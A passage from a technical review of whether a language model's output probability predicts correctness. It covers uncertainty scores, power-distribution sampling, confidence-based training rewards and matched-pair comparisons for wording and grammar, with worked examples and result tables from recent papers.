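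Answer length doesn't fully explain Zenn and Geiping's results. When they replaced log-probability with its average per token, the rank correlations across questions hardly changed, and the grouped correlations became more extreme. However, they didn't compare answers of equal length, and averaging has its own length biases.

They also didn't compare questions of equal difficulty. The closest they came was comparing answers to the same question, which holds difficulty constant, and there the correlation largely disappeared. Much of the correlation across questions therefore probably reflects difficulty.

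A limit of 3,072 tokens per answer may have strengthened the correlations. A solution cut off at the limit usually has no final answer, so it counts as wrong, and it tends to have a low probability because it is long. The limit also prevented a proper test of models that reason at length before answering. When Zenn and Geiping turned on the reasoning mode of the Qwen3 models, many outputs reached the limit without an answer, and accuracy fell on three of the six benchmarks. Their main results therefore cover only models without this mode.

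### Reasoning models

Zhou and colleagues tested five reasoning models, including Qwen3-32B and GPT-OSS-20B, on two years of the AIME, an American mathematics competition, and on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions. One of their scores averages the log-probability of the most likely token at each position. It is close to a length-normalised score, except that it uses the most likely token even when sampling picked another.

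The measure for comparing answers to the same question is the AUROC, calculated for each question and then averaged. The measure for comparing questions is the C-index, the share of question pairs in which the question with the higher accuracy also has the higher average score. Chance level is 0.5 for both.

| Score, averaged over the whole response | Answers to the same question (AUROC) | Different questions (C-index) |
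|---|---|---|
| Log-probability of the most likely token | 0.528 | 0.659 |
| Gap in log-probability between the most likely and the 20th most likely token | 0.615 | 0.740 |

The result for different questions was higher in all 60 combinations of model, benchmark and score, though the 95% confidence interval for the difference excluded zero in only 34 of them. Some of the advantage came from questions that a model always or never answered correctly. Removing these lowered the C-index of the gap score from 0.740 to 0.666. The difference between the two measures was then no longer statistically clear for the gap score, but it was still clear for the score based on the most likely token.

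Pooling the answers from all questions, as many evaluations do, would have hidden this weakness. The gap score's pooled AUROC was 0.80, even though the right answer scored higher in only 58% of the right-wrong pairs from the same question, counting ties as half. The pooled figure could be that much higher because about 99% of all right-wrong pairs compared answers to different questions.

The first 1,000 tokens of a response were almost as good as the whole response for ranking questions by accuracy, but short openings were close to useless for telling right from wrong answers to the same question. The end of the response was more useful for that, though the gap score on the tokens of the final answer alone still had a low AUROC of 0.633.

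An average over a whole response also depends on the kind of text in the response. Digits, mathematical symbols and punctuation had higher scores than ordinary words in all five models, so a response with more formulas can look more certain whether or not it is right. Leaving out the later pieces of words, which are easy to predict, didn't consistently help.

### Voting

A common way to improve accuracy is to sample several answers to a question and choose the most frequent one. If more probable answers were more often right, giving them more weight in the vote should help. Zenn and Geiping tested this with the Qwen3 models on three benchmarks. With low-temperature sampling, plain majority voting usually beat voting weighted by probability. They attribute this to the lack of a consistent correlation between probability and correctness among answers to the same question.

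A second reason may be that, with raw probabilities as weights, one solution could outweigh hundreds of others, and the vote would amount to choosing the single most probable text. If the average log-probabilities of two 300-token solutions differ by only 0.02 per token, their sequence probabilities differ by a factor of e^6, or about 400. Majority voting already takes the model's probabilities into account, since an answer with more total probability comes up more often.

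Zhou and colleagues used weights that varied less, and the results were slightly more accurate than majority voting. They ranked up to 256 responses to each question by the gap score over the last 500 tokens and used the ranks as weights, so the most certain response counted only about twice as much as an average one. Overall accuracy rose from 78.71% with majority voting to 79.71%, and four of the five models improved. A wrong answer can still win the vote even if the ranking is perfect. If four responses give the same wrong answer with a weight of 1 each and the only right response has a weight of 2, the wrong answer wins 4 to 2.

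They gained more from the information about difficulty. They cut generated tokens by 82.4% by drawing fewer responses to questions where the openings of the model's responses had high confidence. With the weighted vote, accuracy was 79.54%, still higher than with majority voting over all 256 responses.

### The case for raw probability

When a user needs only a warning that an answer may be wrong, information about the question's difficulty is useful on its own. *Rethinking Uncertainty Estimation in LLMs* (Aichberger, Schweighofer and Hochreiter, 2024) argues that the raw probability of a single answer serves this purpose better than methods that need many samples. Its measure, G-NLL, is the negative log-probability of the greedily decoded answer, with no length correction.

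Their derivation starts from scoring rules, which penalise a forecast based on the outcome. A scoring rule is proper if reporting the true probabilities minimises the expected penalty. The logarithmic score is the negative log of the probability that the forecast gave to the outcome. The zero-one score is 0 if the forecast gave the outcome the highest probability, and 1 otherwise.

If a model's distribution over texts is used both to forecast a text and to generate it, the expected penalty measures how uncertain the output is. This penalty is the entropy of the distribution under the logarithmic score, and 1 minus the probability of the most probable text under the zero-one score.

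If a model gives three possible answers probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the entropy is 1.03 nats and the zero-one uncertainty, which is 1 minus the probability of the most probable answer, is 0.5. If the model instead gives 0.5 to one answer and 0.01 to each of 50 others, the entropy rises to 2.65 nats, while the zero-one uncertainty stays at 0.5. Estimating entropy requires samples from the whole distribution, but zero-one uncertainty requires only the most probable text. Aichberger and colleagues approximate that text by greedy decoding and take the negative logarithm of its probability, which ranks questions in the same order as 1 minus that probability.

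The derivation gives G-NLL a clear meaning but doesn't link it to truth. Like earlier work, Aichberger and colleagues leave out the part of the expected penalty that reflects uncertainty about the model's parameters, because it is very hard to estimate. That part would capture the uncertainty of a model that is confidently wrong because it lacked data. The zero-one score is also lenient, since it gives the same penalty to every forecast with the same favourite. Theory therefore can't settle which measure predicts errors better.

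The study compared G-NLL with five entropy-based measures, each using ten sampled answers. The six models were versions of Llama 3.1 and Falcon Mamba with 7 to 70 billion parameters, and the questions were trivia questions, Google search queries and elementary mathematics problems. G-NLL had an average AUROC of 0.721 and came first in 13 of 18 scenarios. The best of the other measures, discrete semantic entropy, averaged 0.707. It counts the sampled answers with each meaning and does not use their probabilities. The table gives averages over the six models.

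| Answers and grader | G-NLL | Discrete semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Short phrases, graded by word overlap | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| Short phrases, graded by a language model | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| Full sentences, graded by a language model | 0.62 | 0.61 |

G-NLL does only slightly better than the other measure, but it uses one answer instead of ten. The results depended far more on the grader than on the measure, and part of the high figure in the first row may come from word-overlap grading's bias towards short answers. Both measures were much weaker on full-sentence answers, where wording adds to the uncertainty.

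Aichberger and colleagues also found that on trivia questions, the probability of a greedy answer predicted errors better than the probability of a randomly sampled answer, and that beam search improved slightly on greedy decoding. This supports their use of the most probable text, at least for short answers, where the most probable answer is less likely to be blank or otherwise worthless.

All these results come from one answer per question, so they don't show whether G-NLL could be used to choose between several answers to the same question. They are consistent with the correlations that Zenn and Geiping found across questions.

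### Signals from hidden states

A model's internal activations, or hidden states, may contain information about correctness that is lost by the time the model computes token probabilities. In *Locating Answer-Correctness Signals in Frozen Large Language Models*, Liu, Tang and Tung (2026) compared the two using Qwen3.5-9B. They trained small neural networks to predict whether the model's answer was right, using four kinds of signal: hidden states from one layer, statistics of the token probabilities, the contributions of each layer to the output, and patterns of attention between parts of the text.

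The training data came from 30,000 questions that require combining several facts. The test data included similar questions and three sets of simpler ones that the networks hadn't been trained on: PopQA, Natural Questions and TriviaQA. The table shows AUROC when the model answered from memory.

| Signal | Similar questions | PopQA | Natural Questions | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity, no training | 0.501 | 0.567 | 0.496 | 0.465 |
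| Token entropy, no training | 0.716 | 0.786 | 0.651 | 0.657 |
| Semantic entropy, ten extra samples | 0.790 | 0.876 | 0.758 | 0.917 |
| Hidden states, trained | 0.834 | 0.917 | 0.795 | 0.859 |
| The other three signals, trained | 0.832 | 0.900 | 0.754 | 0.825 |
| Selected combination of all four, trained | 0.839 | 0.924 | 0.814 | 0.874 |

The gap between perplexity and hidden states makes token probabilities look weaker than they are. The hidden-state network learned from thousands of labelled answers, while perplexity is a fixed formula that uses no labels. Perplexity is also length-normalised, and Liu and colleagues didn't report raw sequence probability. Token entropy did much better than perplexity in the same test, and G-NLL reached an AUROC of about 0.72 on short answers from other models.

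Training on labels accounts for much of the difference. The other three signals combined almost matched the hidden states on similar questions but fell further behind on unfamiliar ones. Hidden states were by far the most accurate of the four signals when each was used alone. The weaker signals correctly classified between a third and a half of the answers that the hidden-state network got wrong, so token probabilities may add some information even when hidden states are available.

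The useful information came mostly from the answer itself, as it did for reasoning models. When Liu and colleagues removed the answer's tokens from the input and retrained the networks, AUROC fell by about 0.01 when the model answered from memory and 0.02 when it had a supporting passage. Removing the question or the passage lowered it by at most 0.006.

Trained detectors can also learn which kinds of question a model tends to get wrong. Classifiers given only text, without the model's internal signals, came within a few points of the full detector on questions similar to the training data. They did much worse on some unfamiliar question sets, so the internal signals do add information that transfers. But the main tests again used one answer per question, and a high AUROC on them doesn't show that a detector can pick the right answer from several attempts.

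Liu and colleagues came closer to testing this with a system that retrieves more documents until the detector accepts an answer. If it accepts none, the system returns the highest-scoring attempt. This system had the best average accuracy of those they compared. But the detector also controlled when the system searched for more documents, so the result doesn't show how much of the gain came from choosing better among the attempts.

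## Interventions: what happens when probability is pushed up

Even where probability correlates with correctness, making a model's answers more probable may not make them more accurate. Researchers have raised probability by changing how a model samples text, by keeping the most probable of several answers, and by training a model to be more confident. Accuracy on mathematics problems often rises, in one case from 50% to 75% without any training. But these methods strengthen the model's existing tendencies, so accuracy can also fall, and a training run that improves accuracy at first can later collapse.

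### The power distribution

Much of this work aims at the power distribution, which raises the probability of every possible text to a power α above 1 and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. With α at 2, a text that was three times as probable as another becomes nine times as probable. As α grows, all the probability moves to the mode.

Low-temperature sampling looks similar, but it works on one token at a time, so it ignores how the text might continue. Suppose a model can write only three two-token texts, "ab", "ba" and "bb".

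| Text | Model's probability | Power distribution, α = 2 | Low temperature, same power |
|---|---|---|---|
| ab | 0.44 | 0.55 | 0.38 |
| ba | 0.28 | 0.22 | 0.31 |
| bb | 0.28 | 0.22 | 0.31 |

The first token is "b" with probability 0.56. Squaring the token probabilities increases its lead over "a", so low-temperature sampling starts with "b" 62% of the time. The power distribution starts with "a" 55% of the time, because "ab" is the most probable whole text.

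*Scalable Power Sampling* (Ji, Tutunov et al., 2026) shows that the two methods differ by a single factor. Low temperature weights each token by its probability raised to α. The power distribution multiplies this weight by a look-ahead factor, the sum of the probabilities of all continuations after that token, each raised to α. In the example, α is 2. Only one continuation can follow "a", so its factor is 1. Two equally likely continuations can follow "b", so its factor is 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5. The power distribution's weights are then 0.44² × 1 = 0.19 for "a" and 0.56² × 0.5 = 0.16 for "b".

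*Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) proposed the power distribution as a way to improve reasoning, and describes this factor as a form of planning because it steers the model away from a first step that looks likely but leads only to improbable solutions. But the factor also penalises any opening that the model could continue in many different wordings. In the earlier example about Australia's capital, where Canberra's probability was spread over three phrasings, squaring raises the probability of the single word "Sydney" from 0.40 to 0.56, and a power of 4 raises it to 0.81.

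### Karan and Du's sampler

Sampling exactly from the power distribution would require adding up powers over every possible text. Karan and Du avoid this with the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, which needs only the ratio between the probabilities of two texts. Their sampler uses a power of 4 and builds a solution in blocks of 192 tokens:

1. It writes the next block by low-temperature sampling, also with a power of 4.
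2. It picks a random position anywhere in the text so far, deletes everything from there on and writes a new ending, again at low temperature.
3. It replaces the old text with the new one with probability min(1, (p_new/p_old)⁴ × q_old/q_new). Here p is the base model's probability for the text so far, and q is the probability that low-temperature sampling would write that ending.
4. After ten such attempts it adds another block, and it stops when the text ends or reaches 3,072 tokens.

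The q terms correct for the bias of low-temperature sampling towards probable endings. If the endings came from plain sampling, the rule would simplify to (p_new/p_old)³. The sampler would then accept every ending that made the text more probable, and one in eight of those that made it half as probable. For a solution of average length, this rewriting takes about 8.8 times as many tokens as ordinary generation.

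Karan and Du compared their sampler with GRPO, a standard reinforcement learning method, used to train the same models on competition mathematics with checkable answers. Besides the benchmarks already described, they used AlpacaEval 2.0, in which GPT-4-turbo judges replies to 805 general requests against its own. The table shows the length-adjusted percentage of comparisons won for AlpacaEval and percentage accuracy for the other benchmarks.

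| Model and method | MATH500 | HumanEval | GPQA | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, plain sampling | 49.6 | 32.9 | 27.8 | 1.6 |
| Low temperature | 69.0 | 51.2 | 35.3 | 2.1 |
| Power sampling | 74.8 | 57.3 | 38.9 | 2.9 |
| GRPO | 78.5 | 53.7 | 39.9 | 2.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, plain sampling | 49.8 | 32.9 | 27.8 | 7.1 |
| Low temperature | 62.8 | 52.4 | 30.3 | 5.3 |
| Power sampling | 70.6 | 62.2 | 31.8 | 8.6 |
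| GRPO | 74.0 | 56.1 | 35.4 | 7.6 |
| Phi-3.5-mini-instruct, plain sampling | 40.0 | 21.3 | 27.3 | 14.8 |
| Low temperature | 47.8 | 58.5 | 29.3 | 18.2 |
| Power sampling | 50.8 | 73.2 | 36.4 | 17.7 |
| GRPO | 40.6 | 13.4 | 35.9 | 16.7 |

Power sampling beat plain sampling on every benchmark and came close to GRPO on mathematics without using an answer key. Its answers were also more varied than GRPO's, and it solved more MATH500 problems when one correct answer among several attempts was enough.

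Low temperature alone accounts for most of the gain on MATH500, including 19.4 of the 25.2 points for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The lead over GRPO in programming is less impressive because GRPO training used only mathematics and made Phi-3.5-mini worse at programming. The HumanEval gains also depend heavily on the test set-up. *Power-SMC* (Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo et al., 2026) reports 64.0% for plain sampling from Qwen2.5-7B, nearly twice Karan and Du's figure. In that study, Karan and Du's sampler raised the score by 12 points, compared with 29 in their own paper.

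### What decides whether accuracy rises

A simple identity determines whether a higher power helps on a given prompt. Tomihari and Sato (2026), in *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation*, and Xiao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Power Sampling for LLM Reasoning*, both derive it:

d(accuracy)/dα = Cov(correctness, log-probability)

Correctness is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The covariance is over answers to that one prompt, drawn from the power distribution at the current α. The identity holds because each answer's weight is proportional to exp(α ln p). Raising α slightly makes an answer more likely if its log-probability is above the current average and less likely if it is below. Summing these changes over the right answers gives the covariance.

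Suppose a model gives three answers probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Sharpening does the same thing to these probabilities whichever answers are right.

| Power | Accuracy if only the first answer is right | Accuracy if only the first answer is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.66 | 0.34 |
| 4 | 0.87 | 0.13 |

Xiao and colleagues also write the covariance as P(1 − P)δ, where P is the current accuracy and δ is the average log-probability of right answers minus that of wrong ones. In the first case, the right answer has a log-probability of −0.69 and the wrong ones average −1.37, so δ is 0.67. Accuracy therefore starts to rise at 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.67 = 0.17 per unit of power, while in the second case it starts to fall at the same rate.

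The covariance can change sign as the power grows. Suppose a model has two right answers with a probability of 0.25 each, one common wrong answer with 0.30, and twenty rare wrong answers with 0.01 each. At powers of 1, 2, 4 and 8, its accuracy is 0.50, 0.58, 0.49 and 0.32. Mild sharpening raises accuracy by making the rare mistakes much less likely, but stronger sharpening lowers it by concentrating probability on the common one. Xiao and colleagues prove that at very high powers, the direction of the change in accuracy depends only on whether the most probable right answer is more probable than the most probable wrong one. When the most probable output is empty, as it often was in the search experiments, enough sharpening always lowers accuracy.

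This pattern may explain why low temperature produces such large gains, even though Zenn and Geiping found almost no correlation between probability and correctness among answers sampled at low temperature, outside MATH500. Plain sampling occasionally picks a very improbable token, which can ruin a long solution. Those ruined solutions are improbable and wrong, so they create a positive covariance between probability and correctness. Low temperature removes most of them, and the mistakes that remain often have high probability under the model.

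The best power also varies between questions. Xiao and colleagues tested powers of 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 on 20 MATH500 questions, using Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Karan and Du's sampler. One question did best at a power of 16, another reached 100% accuracy at a power of 2, and several did best in between. Average accuracy was 13 percentage points lower with a power of 2 for every question than with the best power for each question, and 17 points lower with a power of 4. These gaps are probably overestimates, because the best of five noisy results tends to look better than it is.

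Xiao and colleagues then built a method that adjusts the power for each question. Since the method can't check answers, it uses agreement between sampled responses. If the responses that agree with many others also have higher log-probabilities, it raises the power, and if they have lower ones, it reduces it. On MATH500, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reached 81.4% accuracy with this method, compared with 74.8% with a fixed power. However, the method takes a majority vote over its samples, while the fixed-power sampler returns a single answer, so some of the gain may come from voting. Sharpening does harm when the model's most common answer is wrong, and agreement is also a poor guide in those cases.

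### Do the samplers reach their target?

Karan and Du's sampler is slow because each rewrite has to finish before the next can start. Azizi and colleagues instead have the model generate many candidate solutions in parallel at low temperature. At every position, their method raises the probability of each possible next token to the power α, adds up the results, and multiplies the candidate's weight by the sum. The sum is close to 1 when one token has nearly all the probability and much smaller when the probability is spread over many tokens, so candidates with many positions of the second kind lose weight. From time to time the method drops low-weight candidates and copies high-weight ones. On MATH500 with Qwen2.5-7B, it was slightly more accurate than Karan and Du's sampler (71.5% against 70.6%). It took 1.6 times as long as plain sampling, while Karan and Du's sampler took 28 times as long.

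Ji and colleagues estimate the look-ahead factor directly. For each promising next token, they generate several trial continuations, raise each continuation's probability to the power α − 1, and average the results. They report that their method is more than ten times faster than Karan and Du's sampler.

Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026) argue in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling When Test-Time Sharpening LLMs* that none of these methods gets close to the power distribution with a realistic amount of computation. In their tests, Karan and Du's sampler got stuck at high powers, where it accepted almost no endings except more probable ones. Ji and colleagues' average depends almost entirely on the most probable trial continuation, because long continuations differ so much in probability. When Power-SMC ran with 64 candidates, about eight of them held nearly all the weight within 64 tokens, and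 the final candidates had only six distinct openings among them.

If these samplers are only searching for probable text, simpler searches should work about as well. Talwar and colleagues tested this with best-of-N, sampling answers at low temperature and choosing the one with the highest average or total log-probability. They also tested a version with resampling, which generates 16 answers in parallel and, every 64 tokens, keeps and copies the four most probable.

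To see the effect of the true power distribution, they also trained models to match it. Their method, Power-RLOO, uses the base model's log-probability for the whole text as the reward. Reinforcement learning with a reward r ideally multiplies each text's probability by exp(r/β), as described in the opening section. If r is ln p, the result is p × p^(1/β) = p^(1 + 1/β), which is a power distribution. Setting β to 1/3 gives a power of 4.

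| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Phi-3.5-mini-instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low temperature | 63.1 / 31.4 | 75.4 / 35.1 | 41.7 / 29.4 |
| Power-SMC | 70.6 / 31.9 | 76.9 / 35.8 | 46.6 / 28.0 |
| Best-of-N, average log-probability | 67.2 / 32.2 | 77.0 / 36.5 | 43.8 / 28.7 |
| Best-of-N, total log-probability | 62.6 / 32.2 | 75.9 / 36.5 | 43.8 / 28.6 |
| Best-of-N with resampling | 70.0 / 29.7 | 76.9 / 32.6 | 45.6 / 26.5 |
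| Power-RLOO | Collapsed | 78.4 / 41.0 | 43.6 / 29.2 |

Each cell gives percentage accuracy on MATH500 and then on GPQA. On MATH500, Power-SMC improved on low temperature by 7.5, 1.5 and 4.9 points for the three models. Best-of-N with resampling, which is simpler, achieved most of that gain, with improvements of 6.9, 1.5 and 3.9 points. On GPQA, Power-SMC made little difference, and best-of-N with resampling lowered accuracy for all three models. The table doesn't include Karan and Du's sampler, so the argument against it depends on the evidence that it gets stuck.

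Power-RLOO did best on both benchmarks with the instruction-trained Qwen model, but trailed Power-SMC on mathematics with Phi-3.5-mini. With the Qwen base model, it collapsed into answers far too short. Talwar and colleagues conclude that targeting the power distribution accurately helps only if the model already suits the task. Three models are weak evidence for such a general claim, but the collapse is to be expected because the power distribution favours short texts. The team thinks the samplers avoid this problem only because they fail to converge. Karan and Du's results are consistent with that view, since their sampler lengthened the average MATH500 solution from 600 to 679 tokens.

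Mild sharpening also increased the number of MATH500 problems the Qwen model could solve when it had many attempts at each. After training with Power-RLOO at a power of 1.5, it solved more than the untrained model did. Stronger sharpening reduced this number. Talwar and colleagues suggest that mild sharpening brings out solutions the model could already produce but rarely did.

### Picking the most probable answer

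Tomihari and Sato's results also suggest that selection matters more than the exact target. They sampled four answers to each MATH500 question from Qwen2.5-Math-7B and kept the one with the highest average log-probability per token.

| Sampling method | Average accuracy of one answer | Accuracy of the most probable of four | Average log-probability per token, all answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 50.8% | 68.0% | −0.316 |
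| Low temperature | 68.3% | 75.6% | −0.061 |
| Power sampling | 71.4% | 74.2% | −0.077 |

Choosing among four low-temperature answers worked better than taking a single answer from the power sampler, and at least as well as choosing among four power samples. Single power samples were still more accurate than single low-temperature samples, but their average log-probability per token was slightly lower, so higher probability per token can't explain their advantage. Best-of-N may work less well outside MATH500, given the weak correlations Zenn and Geiping found elsewhere.

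Not all the evidence favours simple selection. Zhou, Mehrotra and Liu (2026), in a paper also titled *Reasoning with Sampling*, improved Karan and Du's sampler by changing where it cuts the text. A random cut usually falls in the middle of a calculation, so the new ending follows the same approach as the old one. Their version is more likely to cut where the model's uncertainty about the next token has just jumped, which often marks a choice between approaches. When they rewrote MATH500 solutions 16 times from each of several cuts, the share of distinct final answers was 0.63 after cuts at large jumps and 0.47 after small ones.

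With this change, accuracy on MATH500 rose from 67.4% to 71.9% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 73.1% to 79.0% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Zhou, Mehrotra and Liu then gave best-of-N at least as many tokens as their sampler had used, including tokens in rejected endings. Across two models and three benchmarks, their sampler beat best-of-N in all six comparisons when best-of-N used plain sampling, and in five of six when it used low temperature. So rewriting a solution at its turning points can produce gains that choosing among finished answers does not. These results don't show that the sampler reaches the power distribution, because a good search for probable text could produce them too.

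Sharpening can also interfere with majority voting. *More Correct Mass, Worse Answers* (2026) warns that repeated samples from a sharpened model may settle on a stable but wrong consensus. In the example about Australia's capital, Canberra wins a large vote over plain samples with 60% of the votes, but after sharpening with a power of 2, Sydney wins with 56%.

### Training the sharpening into the model

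A model can also learn to produce sharpened text directly, so that a sampler doesn't have to run for every question. Tomihari and Sato generated solutions to 500 mathematics problems with Karan and Du's power sampler and trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B to imitate them, without checking whether the solutions were correct. The model's accuracy on MATH500 rose from 50.8% to 64.3% with plain sampling and from 68.3% to 72.2% at low temperature. The 72.2% is slightly higher than the original model's accuracy with power sampling.

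*Sharpen Without Search* (Baghaei Potraghloo, Azizi and colleagues, 2026) trains a model on 16 candidates that it writes during training. A frozen copy of the original model scores the candidates, and those that are more probable under the copy's power distribution get more weight. The method also adjusts the weights so that stopping early doesn't raise a candidate's weight, which should help avoid the collapse into short answers. At low temperature, this training raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 70.1% to 78.5% on MATH500 and from 76.1% to 91.1% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. With Qwen3-8B-Base and equally short training runs, the method scored 4 to 5 points higher than GRPO on three mathematics benchmarks, although GRPO had access to the correct answers. Each difference was between one and two standard errors.

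These gains are weaker evidence about probability than they appear because, as Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues note, Qwen2.5-Math-7B improves under many kinds of training, including training with rewards unrelated to correctness. They therefore repeated the experiment on other model families and found smaller gains on MATH500, of 3.3 points for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and 4.4 for a DeepSeek model already trained on checked answers. The Llama model lost 4.8 points when they left out a part of the training that keeps its token probabilities close to those of the original model at low temperature.

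### Confidence as a reward

Other methods use reinforcement learning to reward a model for its own confidence as it trains. *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (2025) found that reinforcing high-confidence outputs improved reasoning without any external supervision. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* compares five rewards of this type:

| Reward | What it measures |
|---|---|
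| Probability | The sequence probability of the response |
| Trajectory-level entropy | Its average log-probability per token |
| Token-level entropy | How concentrated the model's prediction is at each token |
| Self-certainty | How far each prediction is from treating all tokens as equally likely |
| Majority voting | Whether the final answer is the most common one among several responses |

Self-certainty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from a uniform distribution to the model's next-token distribution, averaged over the response. At each position, it depends on the probabilities of all tokens in the vocabulary, regardless of which one the model wrote. With a four-token vocabulary, probabilities of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 give a self-certainty of 0.43, while 0.7, 0.28, 0.01 and 0.01 give 1.32, even though the most likely token has the same probability in both cases.

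The study trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on about 17,000 mathematics problems and tested it on three sets of competition problems. At first, training with the majority-vote reward worked at least as well as training with the answer key. Then accuracy fell while the reward kept rising, because the model's responses increasingly agreed on wrong answers. The researchers tuned the training temperature, the batch size, the number of responses per problem and the penalty for drifting from the starting model, but nearly every setting eventually led to a decline. Even the most stable combination collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or roughly four passes through the data.

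The rewards failed in different ways, two of which match problems from earlier sections. Rewarding sequence probability made responses too short, as searching for the most probable text did. Rewarding the average log-probability per token, or low token entropy, made the model repeat itself, because a loop consists almost entirely of predictable tokens. With self-certainty or majority voting as the reward, performance declined more slowly and did not collapse within the first pass through the data.

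Training by majority vote reinforces the model's initial preference, whether that answer is right or wrong. If the most common answer has a total probability of m, one full round of training ideally raises it to m·e^(1/β) / (m·e^(1/β) + 1 − m). With β at 1, an answer that starts at 0.40 rises to 0.64, 0.83 and 0.93 over three rounds. Actual training steps raise the probability by less.

Rewards based on log-probability compound in a similar way, because they are calculated from the model as it changes. If each round squares the current probabilities, three rounds raise the original probabilities to the eighth power. In the earlier example with one common mistake and twenty rare ones, accuracy would go from 0.50 to 0.58 after the first round, 0.49 after the second and 0.32 after the third. Accuracy can therefore rise and then fall even if the reward is calculated the same way throughout.

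Experiments on single problems support this account. The study trained the model separately on each of 25 MATH500 problems, 100 times per problem, with its average log-probability per token as the reward. In 22 cases, training didn't change whether the model's greedy answer was correct and only raised its confidence in that answer. Two wrong answers became right, and one right answer became wrong.

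Yet training a model on a problem it gets wrong can improve its answers to other problems. The study chose six problems for which the highest-reward response was usually wrong and trained the model on each one separately. The greedy answer changed from wrong to right on two problems outside this training. These were the two problems the model had learned to solve when trained on them directly, so its most confident responses to them already tended to be right. Still, a rise in test accuracy under such training doesn't show that the rewarded answers were correct.

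The number of training problems also matters. Small datasets avoided collapse in these experiments, so the study recommends confidence rewards mainly for brief training on the specific problems a model has to solve. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) finds a sharp threshold in the number of problems, above which the model converges on the same answer to every problem. The reward then reaches its maximum while accuracy falls to chance. Below the threshold, training only sharpens the model's preference on each problem. Near it, runs with identical settings can end either way, depending on random differences early in training. Models that start out confident enough never collapse, even far above the threshold, but none of their answers change, so their confident mistakes remain.

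## Controlled comparisons: separating the answer from its wording

The probability a model assigns to a text depends on both the answer it gives and how that answer is worded. Methods that make whole texts more probable strengthen the model's bias towards both particular answers and particular wordings. A controlled comparison holds either the answer or the wording fixed, so that a difference in probability can show the effect of the other. These comparisons can't help when the model assigns a higher probability to the wrong answer than to the right one.

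### Wordings that compete for probability

Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021), in *Surface Form Competition*, studied the wording problem in multiple-choice tests. In these tests, a language model's answer is usually the listed option with the highest probability after the question. But the model may give some probability to synonyms that aren't listed. If the right option is "computer", any probability on "PC" takes probability away from it, just as the longer phrasings of "Canberra" did in the opening section.

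Their correction divides each option's probability after the question by its probability after a generic prompt for the same kind of task, such as "The answer is". Suppose the right option, "whirlpool bath", has a probability of 0.01 after the question, and the wrong option, "puddle", has a probability of 0.02. After the generic prompt, "whirlpool bath" has a probability of 0.00001 and "puddle" has 0.001. The ratios are 1,000 and 20, so "whirlpool bath" gets the higher corrected score.

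If a wording gets the same share of its meaning's probability after both prompts, that share cancels in the ratio. The ratio then measures how much the question raised the probability of the meaning, which isn't the same as how probable the meaning is. Suppose 80% of the answers in a set of yes-or-no questions are "yes", and for one question a well-calibrated model gives "yes" 0.7 and "no" 0.3. The ratios are 0.7/0.8 = 0.88 and 0.3/0.2 = 1.5, so the correction picks "no", the less likely answer. The correction works best when an option's general frequency carries no information about whether it is right.

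*Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) measures competition between wordings as the probability of all wordings of the options minus the probability of the listed wordings. If all unlisted strings together have less probability than the gap between the top two options, competition can't change the model's choice. For example, if the top two options have probabilities of 0.5 and 0.3 and all unlisted strings together have 0.15, the second option could reach at most 0.45. In the Canberra example, the gap was 0.15 and the unlisted wordings had 0.35, which was enough to reverse the result.

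The paper also found that getting a model to put more probability on the listed options does not always make it more accurate. Where the condition holds, a wrong choice reflects the model's preference among answers, and pooling the wordings would not change it.

### Matched pairs

Grammar allows a cleaner comparison because researchers can make a sentence ungrammatical while changing almost nothing else. Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) explain in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?* why probability can reveal a model's knowledge of grammar when the two versions are compared, yet still fail to separate grammatical from ungrammatical sentences in a mixed collection.

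In their account, a writer starts with a message m and usually expresses it grammatically (g = 1) but sometimes makes an error (g = 0). The probability of a sentence s is then

P(s) = Σ P(s | m, g) · P(g | m) · P(m)

where the sum runs over all messages and both values of g. They assume that each message has exactly one grammatical form and that errors are rare and about equally likely for every message. A grammatical sentence then has approximately the probability of its message, P(m). A sentence with one error has a probability roughly proportional to P(m) · ε/K, where ε is the chance of an error and K is the number of different errors the writer could have made. The message affects both probabilities equally, so it cancels when we compare a sentence with its own ungrammatical version.

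Suppose ε is 1% and K is 100, which makes a sentence with an error 10,000 times less probable than the correct one.

| Message | Grammatical sentence | Same sentence with one error |
|---|---|---|
| Common | 10^−12 | 10^−16 |
| Rare | 10^−20 | 10^−24 |

The grammatical sentence is more probable in both matched comparisons. But the common message with an error is more probable than the rare message without one, so no probability threshold separates the grammatical sentences from the ungrammatical ones. Of the four ways to pair a grammatical sentence with an ungrammatical one, the grammatical sentence is more probable in three, which gives an AUROC of 0.75.

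Real models behave this way. GPT-2 gives the ungrammatical "The moon emerge" a higher probability than "The moons emerge", presumably because people rarely write about more than one moon. Length has a similar effect. Grammatical sentences can be arbitrarily long, so for any ungrammatical sentence there are infinitely many grammatical ones that are less probable.

Hu and colleagues tested their account on 280,000 sentence pairs in English and Chinese. The log-probabilities of the two sentences in a pair were strongly correlated, as they should be if both depend on the same message. This correlation generally weakened as the sentences differed more in meaning. The difference in log-probability within a pair also correlated with the difference in how acceptable people found the two sentences. In English, this second correlation weakened for less closely matched pairs, but in Chinese there was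 no clear trend.

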